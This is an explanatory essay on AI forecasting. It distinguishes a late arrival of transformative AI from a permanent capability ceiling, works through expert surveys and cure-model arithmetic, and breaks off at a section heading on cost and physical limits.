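# Late arrival and a lasting capability ceiling as separate AI scenario branches

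## What separates a late arrival from a lasting ceiling

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually sketch several futures, and nearly always include one in which progress disappoints, with a name such as "slow", "stalled" or "plateau". That name can cover either a late arrival, in which AI powerful enough to change civilisation comes decades from now, or a lasting ceiling, in which AI capabilities stay below that level for good. A government or a research field might want to act quite differently in these two cases, yet for a long time they can look the same to the people living in them.

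### Scenario sets, branches and horizons

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting futures that planners publish together so that a plan can be tested against each one. Nobody has to believe that any single future will happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for policymakers, describes a common way to build a set. Workshop participants list the most important and least predictable forces of change, reduce them to two independent axes (such as fast or slow technical progress and high or low public trust), and cross the axes. Each of the four quadrants becomes a future with a name and a story.

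For *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science combined six uncertainties into five scenarios. It grouped them into three tracks by whether AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. On the slowed track, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by then. The tracks describe the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. The office gives no likelihoods, and it allows that the real future may move from one scenario to another.

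A branch is one future, or one class of futures, within a scenario set. The horizon is the last year the set describes, in this case 2030, with a looser outlook to 2040 after each story. The toolkit recommends looking at least five years ahead and generally no less than 10 to 20. Even a twenty-year set drawn up in 2026 ends in 2046, so it would not cover an arrival in 2060.

### Where the threshold lies

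Both branches have to be defined against a particular level of AI capability. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, proposed one in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay of March 2026. He calls AI transformative once it is capable enough to bring dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He treats this as a rough threshold, and chose it because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

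The looseness is deliberate, and Ord defends it with a story about hikers who plan a route up a mountain through a cloud. They can't name the step at which they entered the cloud, but the idea of being inside it was clear enough to make them rope themselves together. The idea is most useful from far away and least useful at the cloud's thin edge. That suits the question of late or never fairly well, since a ceiling far below the threshold leaves little to argue about. The hard case, which no definition removes, is a ceiling near the threshold, where AI stops improving for good at a level that half the experts already call transformative.

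Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is closely related to transformative AI, and people often use the two terms interchangeably. The glossary of the Government Office for Science set describes AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. Surveys word their definitions differently, so a figure for AGI is of little use without the definition behind it. Ord notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* already counted frontier systems as AGI, though he would set the bar higher. By some definitions, then, the world could have AGI that falls below the transformative threshold.

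*Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses a definition that makes the two branches harder to separate. It takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks and counts AI as transformative if it causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". AI that stopped improving in 2028 and then spread through offices and hospitals over the next fifty years might well qualify, so a lasting ceiling could be mistaken for a late arrival. Ord's examples have a milder form of the same ambiguity, because the ability to take over is a fact about the systems, while mass unemployability is a fact about the economy around them. The branches are easier to keep apart if transformative AI is defined by capability, so that it arrives when systems exist that are powerful enough to have these effects, whether or not anyone has yet put them to full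 use.

### Three paths

Suppose an index scored frontier AI every year, with 100 marking the threshold for transformative AI. The index and the numbers here are invented. In 2028 the frontier scores 60. In the slow climb, the score rises 1.25 points a year and reaches 100 in 2060. In the long stall, it stays at 60 for thirty years, until someone finds a new method in 2058 and the score jumps to 100 by 2060. In the permanent stall, it stays at 60 for good.

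| Year | Slow climb | Long stall | Permanent stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2035 | 69 | 60 | 60 |
| 2050 | 88 | 60 | 60 |
| 2058 | 98 | 60 | 60 |
| 2060 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Branch | Late arrival | Late arrival | Lasting ceiling |

The slow climb and the long stall are both late arrivals, reaching transformative AI in the same year, but an observer in 2035 would not group them together. She would measure 69 in the slow climb and 60 in either the long stall or the permanent one, so she would group the two stalls, which match exactly until 2058. In 2030 she would have even less to go on, because the slow climb would be at only 62.5 and measurement noise could hide the gap.

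A plateau is a flat stretch in capabilities of any length, and it may end. Both a late arrival and a lasting ceiling include one. Published labels blur the difference between a plateau and a ceiling. The "Plateau" branch in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a future in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications, which sounds much more final than a plateau as defined here.

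The shape of a path doesn't determine its end state, and a path with a lasting ceiling can also be mistaken for one that will arrive, because it need not look flat early on. Suppose the frontier gains three points a year from 2028 and then levels out for good at 90. In 2035 it stands at 81, well ahead of the slow climb, but it never arrives. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) drew this kind of curve for human technology as a whole, alongside one that stays flat from roughly the present. He found the flat curve implausible, partly because it implies that humanity has just reached its final condition in the middle of exceptionally rapid change. For AI, the same reasoning counts more against a permanent stall that happens to begin in 2028 than against a higher ceiling.

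Forecasters can distinguish a late arrival from a lasting ceiling by giving two quantities. The eventual-arrival probability, written *p*, is the chance that transformative AI ever arrives. The conditional arrival date is the distribution of the arrival year if it does. Statisticians use cure models for such cases, where some subjects never experience the event and the rest experience it at different times.

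### How long is "for good"?

Bostrom asks people who doubt that a technology will arrive whether their doubt is "really about ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales", and whether they would still doubt it given 50, 200 or 10,000 years. Anyone who claims there is a lasting ceiling needs to answer these questions.

Under the strictest definition, a lasting ceiling is one that never breaks. That is hard to assert because it depends on the hazard rate, the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not yet happened, staying extremely low. Even at a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance that a ceiling still holds after a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and after five centuries it is below 1%. For a ceiling to have any chance of holding forever, the hazard rate must be zero or shrink so fast that the yearly chances add up to a finite sum over unlimited time. Bostrom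 makes the underlying point about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, and he thinks plateaus also become less likely over longer timeframes.

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Anyone who accepts the conjecture and thinks transformative AI is possible can expect a lasting ceiling only if research stops. Bostrom lists ways the conjecture could fail. A technology might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that it stays out of reach however long people try, or people might go on doing research forever and never develop that particular technology.

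A war that ended industrial society in 2050 could also mean that transformative AI never came, though few people would call that a limit on AI. A forecaster who gives a probability for "never" should say whether it includes such catastrophes.

Planners tend to use the loosest definition of a lasting ceiling, which is that AI stays below the threshold for whatever period they are considering. This can be checked, but its meaning changes with the planner. In a scenario set that ends in 2030, an arrival in 2060 would count as a lasting ceiling, which removes the distinction between the branches. Even a century-long period would count an arrival in 2150 as a ceiling, and Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038 and runs from 3 years to 100, leaves roughly a tenth of his probability beyond a century.

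The middle reading is therefore the best one to use. It says that a lasting ceiling holds for as long as there is a civilisation technically able to go on trying. This gives forecasters a definite claim that could prove wrong, and the claim doesn't depend on the length of anyone's planning cycle. The drawback is that a breakthrough would refute the claim in a day, while people still waiting for one in the year 2300 could say only that the ceiling had held so far.

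### Ceilings people meet and ceilings people set

A lasting ceiling could come from physical limits or from steps so difficult that nobody ever completes them. Cost could also impose one, but a cost barrier is less likely to last. Bostrom calculated in 2009 that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. Something that no government could afford now might be an ordinary budget item then. An expensive threshold therefore suggests a late arrival, unless the cost is so large that growth never makes it affordable.

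People could also set a ceiling by choosing not to build what they could build. On the index this looks exactly like the permanent stall, but a parliament could later reverse the choice, which it could not do with a physical limit. Bostrom writes that for this kind of ceiling, relinquishment would have to be "global and permanent", with no country or underground group carrying on and no reversal over tens of thousands of years. He adds that the means of enforcing it, such as worldwide surveillance or technologies that alter people's motives, might themselves transform civilisation.

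Ord prefers a moratorium on development to a pause, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the summary of an interview recorded in July. A pause implies that development resumes automatically, while a moratorium stands until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. A pause therefore belongs to the late-arrival branch, but a moratorium could turn out to be either a late arrival or a lasting ceiling, and nobody could tell which on the day it took effect.

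The details of such a ban would also determine the shape of the path. The options Ord mentions include a cap on capability and a speed limit on yearly gains. A cap would produce something like a stall, and a speed limit would produce something like the slow climb. The same summary raises the worry that a moratorium might leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race once it lifts, which would match the long stall, including its jump.

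### A ceiling is not slow diffusion

Even without a ceiling, daily life can change slowly because existing capabilities take time to spread through firms, states and households. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process from AI research to widespread use into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the making of products from them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

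Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity figures. Although electric motors were available throughout that time, factory owners got large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and hired workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, but they do not predict a capability plateau, though some readers seem to have thought so. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, which the two called strange in a follow-up guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they expect slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because effects build up gradually even when capabilities advance fast. Their essay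 describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's and does not claim that progress would stop there.

Slow diffusion does not affect the invented index. The frontier could stand at 120 while most offices still worked much as they did in 2026. It could also stay at 60 forever while workplaces kept changing for decades as firms caught up with what AI at that level can do. The Government Office for Science scenarios treat capability and adoption as separate uncertainties. Its two slowed-progress futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", follow the same technical path, but in "Slow Burn" few organisations make much use of AI and the economy barely changes, while in "Open Frontier" both adoption and job losses are significant.

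## Splitting a forecast into whether and when

Forecasters can write the conditional arrival date as a curve, *F*(*t*). Out of all the futures in which transformative AI arrives, *F*(*t*) is the share in which it has arrived by year *t*. Multiplying it by the eventual-arrival probability, *p*, gives the ordinary forecast:

chance of arrival by year *t* = *p* × *F*(*t*)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that transformative AI ever arrives and, if it does, a 40% chance that it comes by 2045. Her chance of arrival by 2045 is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. For later dates, the second probability rises towards 100%, so the product rises towards 70%. The remaining 30% is her probability that transformative AI never arrives.

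A forecast split into whether and when has the form of a mixture cure model. A medical model that assumed every patient in a trial eventually relapses would have to treat cured patients as people with extremely late relapses. Similarly, when an AI forecast consists only of dates, any probability the forecaster gives to "never" ends up in the far future, where it looks like a late arrival.

To turn the formula into branches, a planner also has to choose a year that separates "soon" from "late". With 2045 as the dividing year, the forecaster above has 28% on a soon arrival, 42% on a late one (0.7 × 0.6) and 30% on none. A single "slow" branch would combine the last two into 72%. Whether data can help much in estimating *p* is a separate and harder problem, but people can at least state what they believe about it.

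### What a median date leaves out

Forecasts are often reported as a single year. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This is the median of the individual medians from people who entered the project's previous forecasting exercise. A forecaster whose median is 2030 puts half of her probability on such AI arriving after that year or never, and the median doesn't show how much of that half is on 2033, on 2080 or on never.

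The table shows three invented forecasters who would all give 2050 as their median.

| Eventual-arrival probability | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival after 2050 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 40% |

If 2050 passes without transformative AI, the forecaster in the top row expects a long wait, while the one in the bottom row would consider it four times as likely never to arrive as to arrive late. The two would want quite different plans for the second half of the century, but an interviewer who asked them only for a date would think they agreed.

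When *p* is below one half, the forecast has no median arrival date. A forecaster might put *p* at 45% and think that transformative AI, if it ever comes, has an even chance of arriving by 2035. Asked for the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, she should answer "never". Yet she gives a 22.5% chance of arrival by 2035, which could easily be more than the forecaster in the top row gives, so her answer does not imply that she is calm about the next decade.

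### The 2026 expert panel, worked through

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in almost the form the formula requires. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it does.

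AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. People's performance in 2025 sets the standard, and running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post words the bar differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

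The median expert gave an 80% probability that the event would happen. Assuming it does, the experts' quartiles for the year were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

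These experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050, the year most likely to be quoted, is therefore 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points puts it near 2057. The overall chance reaches 75% when the conditional chance reaches about 94%, at some unreported date after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance is 40% by 2047.

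These products are only approximate because they combine medians of separate answers, and the middle answer on probability may come from a different person than the middle answer on timing. Suppose three experts put the chance that AGI comes at 100%, 80% and 40%. For the chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does come, they answer 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. If the expert who is certain of arrival gave the 20%, the one at 80% gave the 90%, and the one at 40% gave the 50%, their overall chances by 2050 are 20%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 20%. If the first and third experts swap their timing answers, the overall chances are 50%, 72% and 8%, with a median of 50%. The published medians would be identical in both cases. Anyone with the individual responses could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's two answers and then taking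 the median.

The remaining 20% is harder to interpret because it combines AGI after 2100 with no AGI ever. It also includes futures in which the technology exists but most panellists don't agree that it does, perhaps because they dispute whether it covers every occupation. A system that a laboratory or government kept to itself would also fall outside the definition, which requires commercial availability.

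*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, criticised an earlier LEAP question on similar grounds. That question was about what panellists would say, but titotal argued that many respondents had probably answered as if it were about what would happen. The post recommended asking directly for the probability of progress, alongside questions that can be scored, to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. The LEAP team changed the wording in its document but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. The newer question also ties AGI to the panel's agreement, so using the 80% as a forecast about the technology assumes that the panel will recognise AGI when it comes.

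An organisation that wants to score forecasts has good reason to ask about 2100 and a vote, because it needs questions that can be settled, and no date will ever prove a prediction of "never" right. It would still have helped to ask how likely AGI is after 2100 if it has not come by then. If the median expert had answered 50%, their probability of eventual arrival would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. Without that answer, the LEAP numbers show only that the median expert's *p* for AGI is between 80% and 100%, leaving aside the chance that the panel misjudges.

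This *p* is for AGI, which the panel seems to treat as a different event from transformative AI. In the same wave, the experts estimated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. That is a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, compared with the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 worked out above. The comparison is loose because it sets an average against a median, but a good part of the panel seems to think that AI could transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

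### When "never" was on the form

Older polls sometimes let experts answer "never". The dates they gave are now of historical interest, since respondents were guessing about a field that has changed greatly, but the polls show how much the answers depend on how the question is asked.

One of the earliest forecasts is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the five points on his graph, which run from 0% for human-level computing within 5 years to 25% for more than 50 years. The points add up to only 62%, and they don't show whether the other computer scientists thought it would never happen, gave no answer, or were counted in some other way.

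Müller and Bostrom also published results from AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006. The attendees included many prominent researchers, among them all the surviving participants of the 1956 meeting that launched AI, as well as graduate students and a few theoreticians. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 23 chose one of the options within 50 years, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". It would be accurate to report that four in five voters expected no such machines before 2056, but that would combine those who expected them later with those who never expected them.

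The same audience was much less likely to answer "never" to related questions. Asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought in a machine, 21% chose "never". For the brain's architecture, 14% did. Perhaps the phrase "every other aspect" put people off, because a person can believe in thinking machines and still doubt that they will simulate grief or a sense of smell. So some of the 41% were probably responding to a demanding definition, rather than expressing a belief that AI will stall at a low level.

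A single-choice answer is also a poor guide to a respondent's *p*. If respondents pick the option they think most likely, someone who gives 40% to "never" and 20% to each of three periods will choose "never", even though she thinks arrival is more likely than not. Another who gives 20% to "never" and 80% to "more than 50 years" will choose "more than 50 years", and her doubt won't show in the results.

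Asking for several probabilities avoids most of this. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked participants at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 by what year they would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to human-level machine intelligence. It defined this as a system that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The form invited people to write "never". Someone who gives a year for 50% and "never" for 90% must put the probability of eventual arrival between 50% and 90%. Of the 35 people who returned the form, three answered in that way and two implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible. The paper calls the poll informal and its respondents self-selected, and warns readers to take it "with a large grain of salt".

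Müller and Bostrom used nearly the same question in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. These groups totaled about 550 people, and 170 replied. Respondents were asked when they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". For each probability, they could choose a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick "never". Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" at the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark.

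Anyone who says the probability of arrival will never reach 10% must also say it will never reach 50% or 90%. Each group is therefore contained in the next, and subtracting one count from the next gives the number of respondents whose answers imply an eventual-arrival probability in each range.

| Implied eventual-arrival probability | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
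| Below 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% to 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% to 90% | 3 | 21 |
| 90% or more | 30 | 142 |
| All respondents | 35 | 170 |

Using the lowest and highest values in each band gives an average *p* between about 82% and 96% for the later poll and between about 81% and 94% for the 2011 poll. Neither report gives an average *p*, and neither range deserves much weight as a forecast, but the ranges show that the polls collected information about *p* as well as about dates.

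Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly matters at the 50% mark, where adding the seven "never" answers back at the late end of the list would move the median by only a few places. It matters more at the 90% mark, where the published median is 2075. With all 28 "never" answers restored, the middle of the 170 answers would fall about 60% of the way through the list of people who named a year, so the median would be later than 2075. The 2075 figure is therefore the median only among people who thought a 90% chance would come at some point.

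Some respondents may also have answered loosely. On an earlier question about which research approaches might contribute to such machines, 17.8% (about 30 people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should have ticked "never" at all three marks, yet only two people ticked it at the 10% mark. The sample also leaned toward people who had attended the AGI conferences. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that they were the largest group, with 72 of the 170 respondents, and the most likely to reply, while only 29 respondents came from the most cited authors.

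In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, returned to a single multiple-choice question. On his behalf, the main American AI association asked 193 of its Fellows when they thought "we will achieve" superintelligence, which it defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, which summarizes Etzioni's article on the results in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that 80 people replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

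Etzioni added the last two of these four numbers and described 92% of the Fellows as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that his headline could just as well have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had taken part in the survey and ticked "more than 25 years", and he objected to being counted among the unconcerned.

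Etzioni's total combines late arrival with a lasting ceiling, which the formula is meant to keep separate. The alternative headline separates them but overstates the result, because ticking a date box doesn't mean that a person is certain. The middle box also covered a wide range of dates. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one Fellow who ticked it: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have been counted in the same category. Walsh similarly complained that the question was so ambiguous and the answers so coarse that it was hard to draw many conclusions.

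The share of experts answering "never" fell from 41% in 2006 to 25% in 2016, but the two polls asked different people about different machines, so they can't show that belief in AI grew. The contrast between single-answer polls and graded polls is more informative. A quarter or more of experts chose "never" when they had to pick one answer, but only a few percent in the graded polls denied that there was even a 10% chance. Part of that gap comes from who attends AGI conferences, and nobody has separated that part from the effect of the question.

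### Surveys and models with no place for "never"

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimate the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a headline forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 in the 2023 survey, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

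Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2023 the researchers replaced those answers with 100,000,000 years. In 2022 they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave. On a chart that ends in 2100, 100,000,000 years is effectively "never". The replacement also keeps these respondents in the sample, which is better than dropping them, and the researchers found that their analysis was not sensitive to the exact number.

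The next step does more to hide *p*. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution always rises toward 100%. A respondent might give 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 30% within 40 because she thinks there is a 35% chance that such machines will ever exist. Her fitted curve will still pass 35% and keep climbing, because nobody asked her where her probability levels off. The 2047 date therefore rests on the assumption that *p* is 100% for everyone, though this affects the next few decades less than the far end of the curve.

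Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance typically said 40 years ahead, while those asked for the probability within 40 years typically said 30%. The gap remained in 2023, when a 50% chance was 17 years away under one framing and 34 under the other. A respondent who says 30% within 40 years might expect the probability to climb slowly to certainty or to rise quickly toward a ceiling.

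Quantitative models and forecasting sites also don't separate late arrival from no arrival. A 2023 table by the research group Epoch AI lists the chance of transformative AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 according to several of them, along with the years when that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. One entry, the semi-informative priors model, estimates the yearly chance of success mainly from how long people have already tried. It gave a 20% chance by 2100, and its 50% and 90% years are both listed as ">2100". The table doesn't show how much of the remaining 80% is for arrival after 2100 and how much is for no arrival at all. The table's weighted average of all the models reached 54% by 2100 but 90% only in 3022. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100, and reached 90% only in 2193.

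A cure model with *p* a little above 90% would produce a curve that climbs 20 points in fifty years and then 7 in the next ninety-three, but so would a forecast with *p* at 100% and a very long tail of late dates. Epoch's numbers are several years old and shouldn't be used as current estimates, but a table of dates from any year would leave the same ambiguity.

### What "no major disruption" takes out

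Many surveys attach a condition to the question. The 2011 Oxford poll used the condition "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues kept that wording for their question on high-level machine intelligence.

The condition lets AI researchers answer without estimating the risk of nuclear war, but it also changes what the answer means. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to a major disruption and thinks the probability of eventual arrival is 90% without one and 40% with one. Her overall *p* is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 82.5%, but the survey records only the 90%. The condition also affects timing, because it excludes late arrivals that follow a war or collapse that sets science back by fifty years and then passes. Excluding disruptions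 makes *F* look earlier and *p* look higher, so both late arrival and a lasting ceiling look less likely.

Respondents also have to decide what counts as a negative disruption to research. A world war clearly does, but a long slump in research funding might not. A treaty that banned the training of more capable systems would disrupt research, yet a respondent who welcomed it might not call it negative. Under the 2011 wording, a treaty would stay in the forecast because it is not a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues excluded human choice more plainly for 39 narrower tasks, telling people to estimate when a leading laboratory could do each one and to ignore whether it would choose to. Answers to that question therefore can't include a ceiling that people set on purpose.

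One pair of results gives a rough idea of how much the no-disruption condition could matter. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, but did not attach the condition to that question. The 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2164 in the 2022 one, many decades later than for high-level machine intelligence, although doing all tasks and doing all jobs sound like nearly the same achievement. Epoch's table puts the 2022 survey at 74% for high-level machine intelligence by 2100. If the two questions described the same event, a 50% chance by 2164 would require respondents to expect at least a 32% chance of a major disruption before then, because 0.68 × 0.74 is about 0.5. That is a high chance to infer from a missing condition. The question on occupations also followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon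 and truck driver, which may have made people more cautious. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

Some questions go further and stipulate that arrival happens. Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that it "will at some point exist", and respondents on average gave a 31% chance to bad or extremely bad outcomes. The overall chance is that figure multiplied by *p*. Their poll implies a *p* of 82% to 96%, which gives about 25% to 30%, subject to the same uncertainty about whose answers go together as in the LEAP example.

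The Forecasting Research Institute's account of its AGI question doesn't mention a condition that science continues undisturbed, so its 80% should already allow for wars, collapses and bans. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel and the AI researchers in the 2023 survey both have a median of 2047, but the two medians mean different things. The researchers give machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, provided that science continues undisturbed. The superforecasters' 2047 is the median arrival year if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI has arrived, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is half of that 80%, or about 40%.

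## What could hold AI below the transformative level for good

A forecaster who puts *p*, the probability that AI ever reaches the transformative level, at 80% thinks there is a 20% chance that something keeps it below that level permanently. Far fewer things could still be stopping AI progress in 2300 than could stop it in 2030, so anyone who proposes a cause for a lasting ceiling has to explain both how it halts progress and why nobody ever overcomes it.

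### Bostrom's plateau futures

Bostrom asked this question about technology as a whole. He sorted humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and "posthumanity", his word for a radical change in the human condition. In the plateau family, technology levels off for good before that change, either at about today's level or somewhat higher. He considered natural law, sheer difficulty and a collective decision to stop as possible causes.

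He dismissed natural law as a barrier because known physics seems to permit the technologies in question. He also distinguished two kinds of difficulty, and the distinction applies well to AI. If the obstacle is a long series of hard steps, each feasible on its own, people will finish the series given enough time, so this kind of difficulty explains only a delay. Difficulty could explain "never" if the job did not break into steps, for example because it required an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can build by trial and error or test in parts. Today's AI doesn't fit that description well, because developers build it by trial and error and a small or flawed model usually works badly rather than failing outright.

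Bostrom also thought that a barrier would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology. A lasting ceiling on AI is a narrower claim, since only AI has to stall, but advances on the other routes could still undermine it. If drugs or genetic changes made people better at thinking, the AI researchers of 2200 would be smarter than those of 2026, and a forecaster who expects a lasting ceiling would need to explain why they still couldn't get past it.

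### Limits of the current method

Developers make today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data and then tuning them further. For more than a decade, they have got better results by increasing network size, data and computing power together, and the regularities they found are known as scaling laws. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), points out that these laws are patterns in past data and don't guarantee useful gains in future. It also reports that some experts think AI works mainly by sophisticated memorisation, with a vast store of knowledge hiding weak reasoning. If they are right, AI could reach a ceiling that only more flexible and data-efficient reasoning would break at a reasonable cost. Other researchers dispute this view, and there is evidence that advanced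 models do carry out key elements of reasoning.

A Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists further ways the method could reach its limits, including a shortage of data. Developers may exhaust the supply of high-quality text within this decade, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse. But developers can use computing power to make good data, as they did with the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero searched for better moves than its network would have chosen unaided, trained the network on those moves, and repeated the cycle until its play was superhuman. Genewein and colleagues think similar methods could make data a source of friction rather than a fundamental obstacle, though they don't rule out a slowdown.

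Another possible limit is what they call the abstraction barrier. An AI trained on human writing learns concepts that people have already formed, and it may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity. Even if they are right, a new training method might remove the barrier, such as one that lets AI learn by interacting directly with the physical world. Progress might then slow to the speed of laboratory experiments, which would be a reason to expect a late arrival.

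Diminishing returns also lead only to delay unless something else limits progress. On the invented index, where the frontier stands at 60 and the threshold at 100, suppose that every ten points take a hundred times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The remaining 40 points would then take 100 million times as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate the frontier would reach the threshold in eight years. At 10% a year, it would take about 193 years. The frontier would stay below the threshold for good only if growth in effective compute stopped, or slowed so quickly that the total never reached the required amount.

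These are all limits of a particular way of making AI, and they would be permanent only if nobody ever found a better one. Someone can believe that the current method will fail and still expect transformative AI to arrive late. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current training and tuning methods are not enough even for AGI, by which they mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They also describe a large research community already working on the missing parts, such as the ability to keep learning after training ends. To conclude from the failure of the current method that transformative AI will never arrive, a forecaster has to assume that this community and all its successors will fail too.

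### Cost, energy and physical limits

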